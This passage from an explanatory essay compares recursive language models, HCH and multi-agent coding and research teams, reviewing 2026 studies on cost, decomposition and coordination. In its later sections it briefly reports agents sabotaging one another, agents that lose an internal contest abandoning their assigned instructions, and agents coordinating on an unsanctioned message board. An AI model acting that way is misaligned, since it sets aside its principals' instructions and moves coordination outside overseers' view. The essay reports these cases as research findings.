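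The theorem shows that a suitable model exists, but not that training would find one. The proof also starts from a program that already solves the problem and turns each of its steps into a question, so the split is given in advance. No such program exists for a question about lawsuits, and an analyst would have to hope that the model can invent a good split. Every answer must be correct, but at the error rates of real models, a tree with billions of calls would almost certainly contain mistakes, and the construction has no way to catch them.

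The theorem also does not limit the total amount of computation. The recursion depth may be exponential, and separate branches may repeat the same questions. Suppose that finding one symbol takes three questions about neighbouring symbols one step earlier. Twenty steps back, the tree has 3^20 calls (about 3.5 billion) but only 41 different questions. Storing answers for reuse would remove most of this repetition, but neither the basic recursive model nor HCH does this.

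Since S(n) is at least n, the whole problem has to fit in one context, so the theorem doesn't apply to 30 million tokens of annual reports. Recursive models deal with computations that are too long for one context, while RLMs deal mainly with inputs that are too long. In the theory, shallow recursion has no advantage over repeated summarising, but an RLM at depth 1 can easily beat summarising in the experiments because real summaries are far from perfect and the variables in a Python session can hold much more than one context.

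### Learning to search

Yang and colleagues then trained small models to use calls and returns. In one set of puzzles, the model had to decide whether a list of true-or-false conditions could all hold at once. It gave one unknown a value and called itself to check whether the other unknowns could be given values that met the conditions. If not, it tried the opposite value. An ordinary solver produced the training examples, so the model was copying a way of splitting the problem that people had designed.

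The trained model had 3 billion parameters. It correctly answered 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, though it had seen no hard puzzles in training. The best of four much larger models scored 52.9% on the hard puzzles, where guessing gives 50%. This comparison favors the trained model, because the larger models were prompted but not trained on these puzzles. The drop to 64% suggests that errors still accumulate more in longer searches.

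In a second, fairer experiment, three identical small models learned from the same solver's records to work out who wins from positions in Go on a 4 by 4 board. One wrote its whole search into a single text, one could erase finished reasoning and keep a summary, and the recursive one used calls and returns. On new positions similar to the training ones, the single-text model reproduced the solver's search exactly in 73.4% of cases, the erasing model in 71.0% and the recursive model in 91.8%. When the test positions needed longer searches than any in training, the figures fell to 1.0%, 5.6% and 38.5%. The recursive model's longest context was 54 tokens, compared with 16,356 for the single-text model.

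Part of the benefit may come from discarding the reasoning behind an answer when a call returns. Mistakes in that reasoning then can't lead to the kind of further mistakes that Sinha and colleagues found in long contexts, though the caller still receives any wrong answer.

Complete isolation proved impractical for the puzzles. The scaffold included the original problem in every call and kept each sub-question beside its answer to make clear what the answer referred to.

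### Longer problems than in training

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues asked whether calls and returns help only by keeping contexts short, or whether hiding the rest of the problem also changes what a model learns. They use "recursive language model" to mean a model with calls and returns, not one whose prompt is stored in Python.

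The models evaluated nested expressions and kept only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling gives 4, squaring gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Two copies of a small model were trained on the same calculations. One read the complete written record at every step, and the other only the sub-problem it was working on.

On new expressions of the kind used in training, the two did about equally well once they had enough examples. The theory predicts this. If a rule takes k bits to describe, and a learner picks the shortest rule that fits m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most

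(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

A model that reads the whole record can also represent the recursive rule by first working out which part of the record is relevant. This extra step lengthens the description by at most a constant factor plus a fixed number of bits, so the guarantee is only slightly weaker.

The difference appeared on calculations longer than any in training, whose records ran to at most 595 tokens:

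| Length compared with the training limit | Sees only the sub-problem | Sees the whole record |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit to the limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The model given the whole record ended up about as accurate as guessing one of ten digits at random. Yang and colleagues suspected that it had learned shortcuts, rules that fit the training examples but depend on something irrelevant. To test this, they planted a number deep in the record that always equalled the final answer in the training examples but not in the test examples. On the test examples, the model given the whole record was right 7% of the time and copied the planted number 93% of the time. The model given only sub-problems did not have the number in its input when it answered, and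 it was right 87% of the time. Five other planted shortcuts gave similar results.

HCH's narrow messages are easier for a person to judge, and they may also prevent shortcuts. A subagent that can see "none" entered for the last forty companies may learn to repeat that answer, which it can't do if it sees only its own report.

The guarantee covers only sub-problems that appeared in training, though the larger problem containing them can be new. This may be why Lee and Kim's models could not generalize from 8-digit to 16-digit multiplication, where the individual contexts also contain longer numbers. Each sub-problem in these experiments also stated everything needed to solve it. A brief about annual reports often doesn't, and hiding the surrounding context then removes necessary definitions along with the distractions.

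### Stored prompts and pointers

A variable in an RLM works much like a pointer in strong HCH. The first call can pass a 200-page report to another call by writing the variable's name in a line of code, without reading the report. It can also run a program on the report, such as a word search. Hugh has no search command in HCH, so to find a word in 300 reports he must ask copies of himself to read them.

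In other respects the variable is more limited. At depth 1 it works as a pointer only for the first call. The code opens it and pastes the text into the sub-call, which can't open anything else. This is fine when a whole report fits into one sub-call. If a report were too long and the code split it up, the sub-call reading page 31 couldn't look at page 12, just as in weak HCH. From depth 2, a sub-call can have its own Python session and explore the text it received, but the caller still decides how much text to pass. In strong HCH, the caller can include a pointer to the whole report, which adds only a few characters.

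Ought's pointers can also refer to agents, so a worker can question the same agent again. Claude Code's subagents allow similar follow-ups, but an RLM's sub-call ends when it replies. If the answer "none" for company 45 looked wrong, the first call could send the report out again with a more precise question, but the new call would have to read all 100,000 tokens again and would not have access to the earlier call's reasoning.

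Ought's pointers also never change what they refer to, whereas code in a Python session can overwrite a variable. For example, a second loop that stores shorter replies in `answers` would erase the first set, including any remarks about doubtful cases.

Prime Intellect sees an advantage in the fact that an RLM never summarises its context, and so avoids the loss that summaries cause. The stored prompt does stay complete and can be reread, but the replies can still lose information, as when a 200-page report is reduced to the word "none". A person who reads the loop can confirm in a minute that all 300 reports went out with the same question. To find out what "none" meant in the reply from call 45, they would still have to read the report or, if the program kept it, the call's reasoning.

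## Agents that work as peers (2026)

An RLM's sub-call ends when it replies, and an ordinary subagent reports only to the agent that started it. Some 2026 systems drop both limits. Their agents keep running after their first task, share files and task lists, and message each other directly, so the record of who contacted whom no longer forms a tree.

### Teammates in Claude Code

Claude Code has an experimental feature called agent teams, which users have to switch on. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a team consists of:

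- a *lead*, the user's main session, which starts the other agents, assigns work and combines the findings
- *teammates*, each a full Claude Code session with its own context window
- a shared *task list*, which shows whether each task is pending, in progress or completed
- a *mailbox* for each agent, a file in which the others leave messages

The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate that has finished one can claim the next. Teammates can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, and a lock stops two of them from claiming the same one. A new teammate starts with about as little context as an ordinary subagent, but any teammate can then message any other by name.

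Teammates can't start other teammates, though they can start ordinary subagents. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most jobs. It recommends one session or subagents, rather than a team, for sequential work or edits to a single file.

Suppose the analyst gives the 300 annual reports to a team of five. The lead divides the reports into batches, and each teammate sends the reports in its batch to subagents. The teammate responsible for company 12 decides that a dispute over hiring software counts as a lawsuit over AI, and tells the other four. The teammate responsible for company 45 adds this to its brief, which corrects the false "none". But if the first teammate had decided that such disputes don't count, and the others had followed that decision, the table would omit all of them. It would also lack the inconsistent entries for similar disputes that might have prompted the analyst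 to check.

### A compiler without an orchestrator

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a team with no lead at all. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports on 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions for a processor. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 and shared one repository of code. Each repeated the same cycle:

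1. Start a new session with an empty context window, and read the project's notes on its progress.
2. Choose a task and claim it by adding a small text file to the repository. If another agent has already claimed it, choose again.
3. Do the work, merge in the other agents' changes, upload the result and delete the claim.

The agents sent no messages and learned about each other's work only through the repository, which also preserved the project between sessions. After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC with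 all of GCC's optimisations turned off. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM compiler tools, who likened the compiler to a competent textbook implementation by a strong team of undergraduates.

No orchestrator had to split this job, because each failing test was a separate task with a clear finish. This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, where the only test was whether the whole kernel compiled and ran. All 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a program that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel failed, the problem was in the selected files, so different agents could look for different bugs. A person supplied the decomposition, as in MAKER's million-move puzzle.

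Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had less success with peers. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents that coordinated through one shared file with locks. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for the whole project. Cursor then switched to a hierarchy in which planners create tasks and start sub-planners for parts of the code, while workers carry out the tasks without coordinating with one another. Hundreds of agents in this hierarchy wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week.

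Both projects began with equal agents and locks, so equality alone can't explain the difference. Cursor's later planners ensured that some agent would eventually have to work on the hard parts, and Carlini's tests may have had the same effect. The models also differed, and Lin found that some were much better than others at long unsupervised work.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

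Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports experiments that put groups of agents in increasingly difficult situations. In the easiest, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They all had the same prompt, and each had its own machine and access to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the same code.

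| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens used | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |
| Coordinating agents | 266 | 27 million | about 100,000 |
| Coordinating agents, counting only flaws in the core code | about 133 | 27 million | about 200,000 |

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable when only the core code is counted. The coordinating agents appear three times as efficient overall, but roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the core directories, and the independent agents were confined to those directories. The last row includes all the tokens the coordinating agents used outside the core, so it may understate their efficiency within it.

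Much of their advantage could therefore come from the freedom to look where flaws were easy to find. A comparison with independent agents given the same freedom would have tested this, but Anthropic reports none. The coordinating agents also built tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so together they found many more than either did alone.

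### Shared code

In Anthropic's next experiment, unlike in the search for flaws, one agent's oversight could spoil another's work. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Some swarms had to organise themselves, some received a list of roles, and some had an agent as chief executive. All the games were bad, and the form of organisation made little difference.

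How the agents worked together depended heavily on which model they used. Anthropic tracked how many proposed changes reached the main version of the game and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents.

| Model | Proposed changes merged | Code shared between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | Agents worked on the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
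| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little, as agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | A relatively large amount |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposed changes and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but most remained unfinished. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly collaborating. An orchestrator achieves a similar result by giving each subagent a separate part. Sonnet 5 came closest to real teamwork, but this did not produce a better game.

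Even when changes merge cleanly, the resulting program may not work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program. The agents could message each other but not see each other's code. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Messaging reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

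In a small follow-up, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent adds another feature that has to work, some decline is expected. Based on the two-agent rate, success would fall to 57% with three agents and 47% with four if the features were independent. The rest of the decline presumably comes from poor coordination.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs. The most common cause of failure, at 42%, was that an agent had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In another 32%, an agent did not keep a promise. Carlini's agents were less exposed to these failures because they merged one another's code throughout and could run the tests on the result instead of relying on a description of it.

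### Facts that only one agent knows

Dividing information between agents can also prevent a group from using it. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Suppose four people are choosing between two job candidates. All four know three strengths of candidate A and one of candidate B, and each privately knows one further strength of B. Together they know three strengths of A and five of B, but each person alone knows three of A and two of B. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of such tasks, which found that human groups spend far more time discussing what everyone already knows than what only some members know. They also choose correctly much less often than groups in which everyone has all the facts.

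Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, which discussed the options and then voted. One agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 runs, while groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. Four coin tosses would produce at least three votes for the better option 31% of the time, so most of the models did no better than chance in groups. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) also reports consistent failures and introduces a set of 65 such tasks for studying them.

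A team of models can do worse than its best member even when it is told which member that is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four different models discussed questions from five standard tests for four rounds and then voted. The teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. Telling them which member was the expert helped only a little, because they tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. Larger teams did this more.

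In HCH, each copy reports to the copy that asked it a question instead of voting. The asking copy can weigh a decisive fact from one answer against vague impressions from three others. It resembles Anthropic's single agent with all the facts, as long as each copy mentions what it knows. But a copy asked only "which candidate is better?" might reply "A" and leave out a strength that only it had seen.

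Compromise has a benefit, though. When Pappu and colleagues told one member to sabotage its team, the result hardly suffered.

### Incompatible instructions

Anthropic also tested agents whose goals conflicted. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled.

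In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losing agents stopped following their instructions. This was peaceful, but the agents had decided among themselves which instructions to carry out. In a tree, a common parent could have noticed before work began that the three assignments were incompatible, but agents that belong to different users may have no common parent.

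### Copies that choose alike

The agents in most of these experiments were copies of one model, and they often made the same choice where people would have varied. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic told a swarm that each agent should create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They all checked it so often that in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

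Part of the similarity can come from what the copies read. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four copies to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in something. The aim was for a third of the group to join. Each prompt could include an identifier, a long string of random digits unrelated to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat the identifier as a number and join if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

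This worked about as well as independent random choices when each copy had a different identifier. When all four received the same identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected by chance. Telling each copy to choose at random, independently of the others, reduced these figures only to 61% and 69%.

Discussion can make agents even more similar. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had agents with different roles assess code, job applicants or scientific papers over several rounds, and showed them the group's earlier assessments each time. The agents' scores converged, moved towards the ends of the scale and became harder to change. Teams that wrote code produced fewer security flaws overall, but some types of flaw became more common. When agents assessed applicants, one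 biased agent influenced the others, and its influence persisted after the researchers removed that agent. This seems to conflict with Pappu and colleagues' result on sabotage, but a group may find it harder to reject a biased judgement than a wrong answer to a factual question.

Neither repeated runs nor a mixture of models solved the problem for Ganesh and colleagues, partly because different models often make the same errors, which voting can't remove.

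Copies of Hugh would be even more alike, because two copies with the same question always give the same answer. This isn't a problem when HCH divides up work, since the parent gives the copies different questions and they never have to decide among themselves who does what. But ten copies given the same task list and identical instructions would all choose the same task unless something distinguished them, such as a number each. Carlini's random selections of kernel files distinguished the 16 agents, and private identifiers did the same for the agents in Ezaki and colleagues' groups.

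### Messages between branches

In Christiano's definition, copies of Hugh communicate only through questions and answers. Removing that limit has clear benefits. A shared task list can stop agents in different branches from proving the same lemma thousands of times. An agent that discovers something halfway through its work can tell every other agent that needs to know, and two agents building parts of the same game can agree on a style that nobody chose in advance.

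When agents can message each other directly, agreement between branches is weaker evidence, because one agent may have convinced the other. A persuasive false message can also reach every agent without passing through a parent that might have stopped it. Claude Code labels these messages, as it does subagents' reports, so that they don't carry the user's authority, but the label would not stop a false statement about company 45.

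Strong HCH allows some contact between branches through pointers to agents. Each pointer refers to a fixed state of an agent, so one copy's conversation with that agent can't affect the answers another copy gets from the agent. A message to a Claude Code teammate, by contrast, enters the context window that the teammate uses for its later work.

HCH's separation holds by definition, but in a real system a designer has to enforce it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

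## Subagents compared with a single agent at equal cost

Anthropic's research system used several times as many tokens as the single agent it outperformed, so its results could not show whether dividing the work had helped. Later studies compared teams with single agents at equal cost or with equal budgets.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had coding agents build complete programs. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones:

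- NL2Repo supplies a written specification of a Python library.
- ProgramBench supplies a program's documentation and a working copy of the program, called the *reference program*, which the agent can run on any input.

The score was the share of hidden tests that the finished program passed. Since agents never saw these tests, they had to judge for themselves when they were done.

Every run used Codex. In one setup, an agent worked alone. In the other, an extra sentence allowed it to delegate to up to 20 subagents at once, all working on the same files. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete or after four hours. The researchers scored a copy of the work every five minutes so they could compare the setups at equal time, at equal cost, and at the end of the runs.

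| Benchmark and model | Alone | With subagents | Cost alone | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents added 1.2 to 4.7 points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as a single agent. The gains are uncertain, although subagents scored higher in all four comparisons. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain on NL2Repo runs from −3.3 to 8.4 points. More than half of the largest gain came from one task, on which the single agent scored 13% and the agent with subagents scored 88%.

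At equal cost, the single agent usually did better. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, it averaged 67.6% after spending $3, while the teams scored zero because they had no working program yet. That cut-off disadvantages teams that are still partway through their work, but they took the lead only after spending about four times what the single agent spent before stopping on its own. Using the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna for the subagents didn't help, since those teams finished about two points below the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more.

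Subagents saved time on NL2Repo, where teams averaged 47% after five minutes and single agents averaged 17%. NL2Repo's tests check each module of a library separately. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so a team scores nothing until it has joined the parts, and teams had no early lead there.

### The atlas task

On ProgramBench, subagents helped more with hard tasks. In one of these, atlas, the agent must rebuild a tool for managing database structure. Lyu and colleagues also tried a single agent with one sentence added to its prompt, in which they told it to try every command, option and input format on the reference program before writing any code, record the results, and check each one again before finishing.

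| Model | Alone | With subagents | Alone, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47% for $2.20 | 77% for $31.00 | 75% for $3.80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70% for $3.50 | 79% for $9.70 | 73% for $1.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% for $4.70 | 90% for $11.70 | 88% for $5.00 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence produced nearly all the benefit of the subagents for about an eighth of their cost. It could replace them because they had mostly served the same purpose. In one set of 30 runs on the random tasks, only 7 of 331 subagents wrote any files. The others shared the checking, running the reference program and reporting what it did, while the main agent wrote the code.

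The single agent's weakness was stopping too soon. The researchers read 17 of its runs on hard tasks, and each ended just after one of the agent's own checks passed. Those checks were often narrow. When rebuilding a database tool called skeema, the agent never tested its program on a working database. When rebuilding gittype, a typing tutor, it merged error messages with ordinary output before comparing its program with the original, so it couldn't see that its program sent error messages to the wrong place. Between 56 and 75 hidden tests failed for that reason alone.

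Atlas is a favourable example, though. Across 16 hard tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents added 8.8 points on average and the sentence added 6.7, but the medians were 4.9 and 1.3. The sentence helped a lot on a few tasks but very little on a typical one. With the two newer models, its average effect was close to zero. It also did not help GPT-5.6 Sol in another company's scaffold, in a test of four tasks with one run each. Because NL2Repo has no reference program, the researchers instead told the agent to check every example in the specification, and its scores fell on all four tasks they tried.

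The evidence that checking made the difference is also incomplete. The researchers counted how often each run tried both programs on the same input. With GPT-5.6 Sol, teams did this a median of 17 times, against 15 for single agents, yet gained 8.8 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, teams did it 56 times against 19, but gained only 2.8 points. The coverage of the checks probably matters more than their number.

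Lyu and colleagues conclude that subagents help less as models improve, since the average gain on the hard tasks fell from 8.8 points to 6.0 and then 2.8. The decline is clear on atlas, but much of the fall in the average comes from the task quinn, where a module written by one of GPT-6.1 Sol's subagents delayed every request by 30 seconds and the team of agents finished 28 points behind the single agent. Without quinn, the average gain falls only from 8.1 to 4.9. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

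### Fresh sessions

If stopping early were the whole problem, a single agent that couldn't stop should catch up. The researchers therefore chose three hard tasks and told the agents to continue every time they stopped, until a time budget ran out. Single agents had up to 20 hours. Teams usually had four, because they spent money much faster, and their prompt now told them to use subagents aggressively and give each one its own module to write. The scores with GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost were:

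| Task | Cost | Alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| delta, which displays differences between files | $260 | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets | $269 | 75.8% | 77.7% |
| solar, which compiles the language Solidity | $48 | 56.4% | 45.7% |

The delta team later reached 91.5%, for a total of $1,201. The single agent gained only half a point in its last eight hours, so it probably would not have caught up even with a larger budget.

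One possible cause was context rot. To test this, the researchers took the single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours and continued from it in two ways. One agent kept its old conversation, which the program summarised when it grew too long. The other started a new session every three hours, with an empty conversation and the code left by the last session. They ran both versions on all three tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The fresh sessions were ahead after the first hour in all six comparisons, but ended clearly higher in only one, delta with GPT-6.1 Sol.

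The agent that kept its old conversation spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it passed the same tests as before. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a range of features, and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. At a total cost of $153 per approach, restarting a single agent worked about as well as using subagents: two chains of fresh sessions reached 91.7% and 89.3%, a team of subagents that started from nothing reached 90.1%, and the agent that kept its conversation reached 82.5%.

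Such a chain works much like Ought's Relay, except that reading the notes takes up very little of a three-hour session.

### One file or twenty-two

On delta, fresh sessions did not bring GPT-5.6 Sol up to the team's score, and all the single agents scored at least 5.5 points below the team at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues suspect that this was because of how the code was organised. The single agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote 22 files, none with more than 12% of the code. Smaller modules are usually easier to change without breaking something else.

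This explanation rests on observation, since no one reorganised the single agent's code and let it continue. On lightningcss, the single agent also wrote one file but scored about as well as the team. The closest thing to a test was a control on delta, in which a single agent without subagents received the team's instruction to work module by module. In four-hour runs it averaged 57.6%, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary single agent and 67.9% for teams. The instruction accounts for at most about a quarter of the team's lead.

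Dividing the code also caused failures. On solar, the main agent added a check that rejected any text followed by a line break, as every import line in the language is. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and all passed. In an extra experiment on an interpreter for the language Lua, subagents wrote the nine standard libraries while the main agent wrote the core. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent provided it. That omission explains 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent's version passed. A parent who splits a problem has to notice any necessary work that none of the parts includes, and in HCH that is the job of the copy of Hugh who asked the questions.

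The researchers repeated parts of the study with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, running each combination once. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. On solar, where the Codex team had done badly, the Claude team scored 91.5% for $167, while the single agent scored 81.3% for $102. A result from three tasks evidently doesn't carry over from one product to another. Lyu and colleagues also discuss work by Samway and colleagues, who built their own team of agents, ran it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks and found the largest gains on easy ones.

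### Google's comparison of team structures

Programming is only one kind of work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, covered six kinds, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- *independent*, in which agents work separately and the program joins their answers without comparing them
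- *centralised*, in which an orchestrator hands out the work and combines the results
- *decentralised*, in which the agents debate with one another
- *hybrid*, in which an orchestrator is in charge but agents can also exchange messages

All of them had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. A revision in April 2026 brought the number of combinations tested to 260.

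| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

Averaged over all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. That average includes a gain of 81% on financial analysis and a loss of 70% for independent teams in Minecraft. A question about a merger splits naturally into news, company filings and effects on the business, and one agent can look into each. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a player looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in place and crafts the wall. The centralised teams gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting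 to a third. The first two jobs used up the budget needlessly, because any agent can look up a recipe instantly and see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases on the two benchmarks they added in the revision. Its statistical support is weaker than it looks, because the term in their model for a shrinking benefit from extra agents does not pass the strictest test. The term that does pass shows that teams score higher where single agents score higher.

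The study's most quoted figures concern errors. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of the first version, Kim and Liu (2026) wrote that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' records, not how many more mistakes the teams made. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, centralised teams 53.7% and independent teams 63.0%, or about 1.2 times the single-agent rate. In the revised analysis, the amplification figure has no significant effect of its own on performance.

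The independent design is also unusually poor, since nothing in it compares or reconciles the answers. In HCH, a copy of Hugh does this at every merge, which makes the centralised teams the closest match. Those teams failed to refer back to something already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents, so an orchestrator can recover some of what is lost through narrow messages.

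The budgets may not have been fully equal. The single agents achieved 67.7 successes per unit of tokens and the centralised teams 21.5, with almost the same success rate, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. That would make their gains less impressive and their losses worse. At 4,800 tokens, no agent came close to filling its context window, so the study could measure the overhead of coordination but was unlikely to detect the benefit of a fresh context.

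The model's predictions are best confined to familiar kinds of task. It picks the best structure for 87% of the held-out combinations, but these came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit it. On held-out data, it explains 37% of the variation in scores in the revised paper, down from 51% in the first version. Nobody seems to have replicated the study independently. Other comparisons with matched budgets point in a similar direction. In one by Tran and Kiela, cited by Lyu and colleagues, a single agent outperformed a team when both had the same number of thinking tokens. *AdaptOrch* (Yu, 2026) is more favourable to teams and reports improvements of 12% to 23% from fitting the structure to each task, but its baseline was a fixed structure and it used small models such as GPT-4o mini.

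### Larger teams

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns T that a team of n agents takes:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For large teams, doubling the number of agents multiplies the turns by about 3.3. The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, while a single agent took about seven. The researchers derived it from averages over different team structures, so it mixes the effects of size and structure. *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on managing programmers, likewise argues that each new team member adds lines of communication. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a milder pattern in agents that build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens rose with every agent added.

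### Anthropic's advice to remove subagents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) gives similar advice to companies that build agents with its models. It recommends moving many subagents' work back into the main agent's loop, especially when their job is to sort requests, write plans or cover one subject area. The main agent instead gets *skills*, sets of instructions and tools that it loads only when a task needs them. Specialised knowledge then requires no handoff, because the agent that needs it reads it directly.

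Many of the designs that Anthropic criticises had one subagent for each department, copying the company's organisation chart. One customer had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single chat window, which made replies slow and their style inconsistent. Some proposed systems put a classifier, a fixed sequence of reasoning steps and several branches under an orchestrator. Reviewers often replied that a clear prompt, four or five simple tools for fetching data and firm limits on the output would handle most requests.

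The advice keeps subagents for three situations:

- A single agent measurably gets worse as its context fills up.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, each with a fresh context that nobody needs afterwards.
- The agent has trouble choosing among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

Anthropic also considers subagents effective for verifying work and for giving different parts of a system different permissions. Its guidance for Claude Code also suggests using them for small side tasks. For example, someone building a new feature may need to know how an existing service handles logins, and Anthropic notes that finding this out does not require the project's full context.

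The evidence comes from comparisons at several enterprise customers, where a single agent with skills "frequently outperformed" the alternatives on quality, often with lower cost and less delay. Anthropic has not published these comparisons, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences were or whether the budgets matched. Companies that seek help may also be the ones whose subagents were working badly. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) describes the same simple design in shopping agents that Anthropic's customers already use, which shows that the design works but not that it works better than the alternatives. The three exceptions are still consistent with the research, since the financial questions in Google's study had parallel parts and the context filled up in the long runs on delta.

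### The annual reports in sequence

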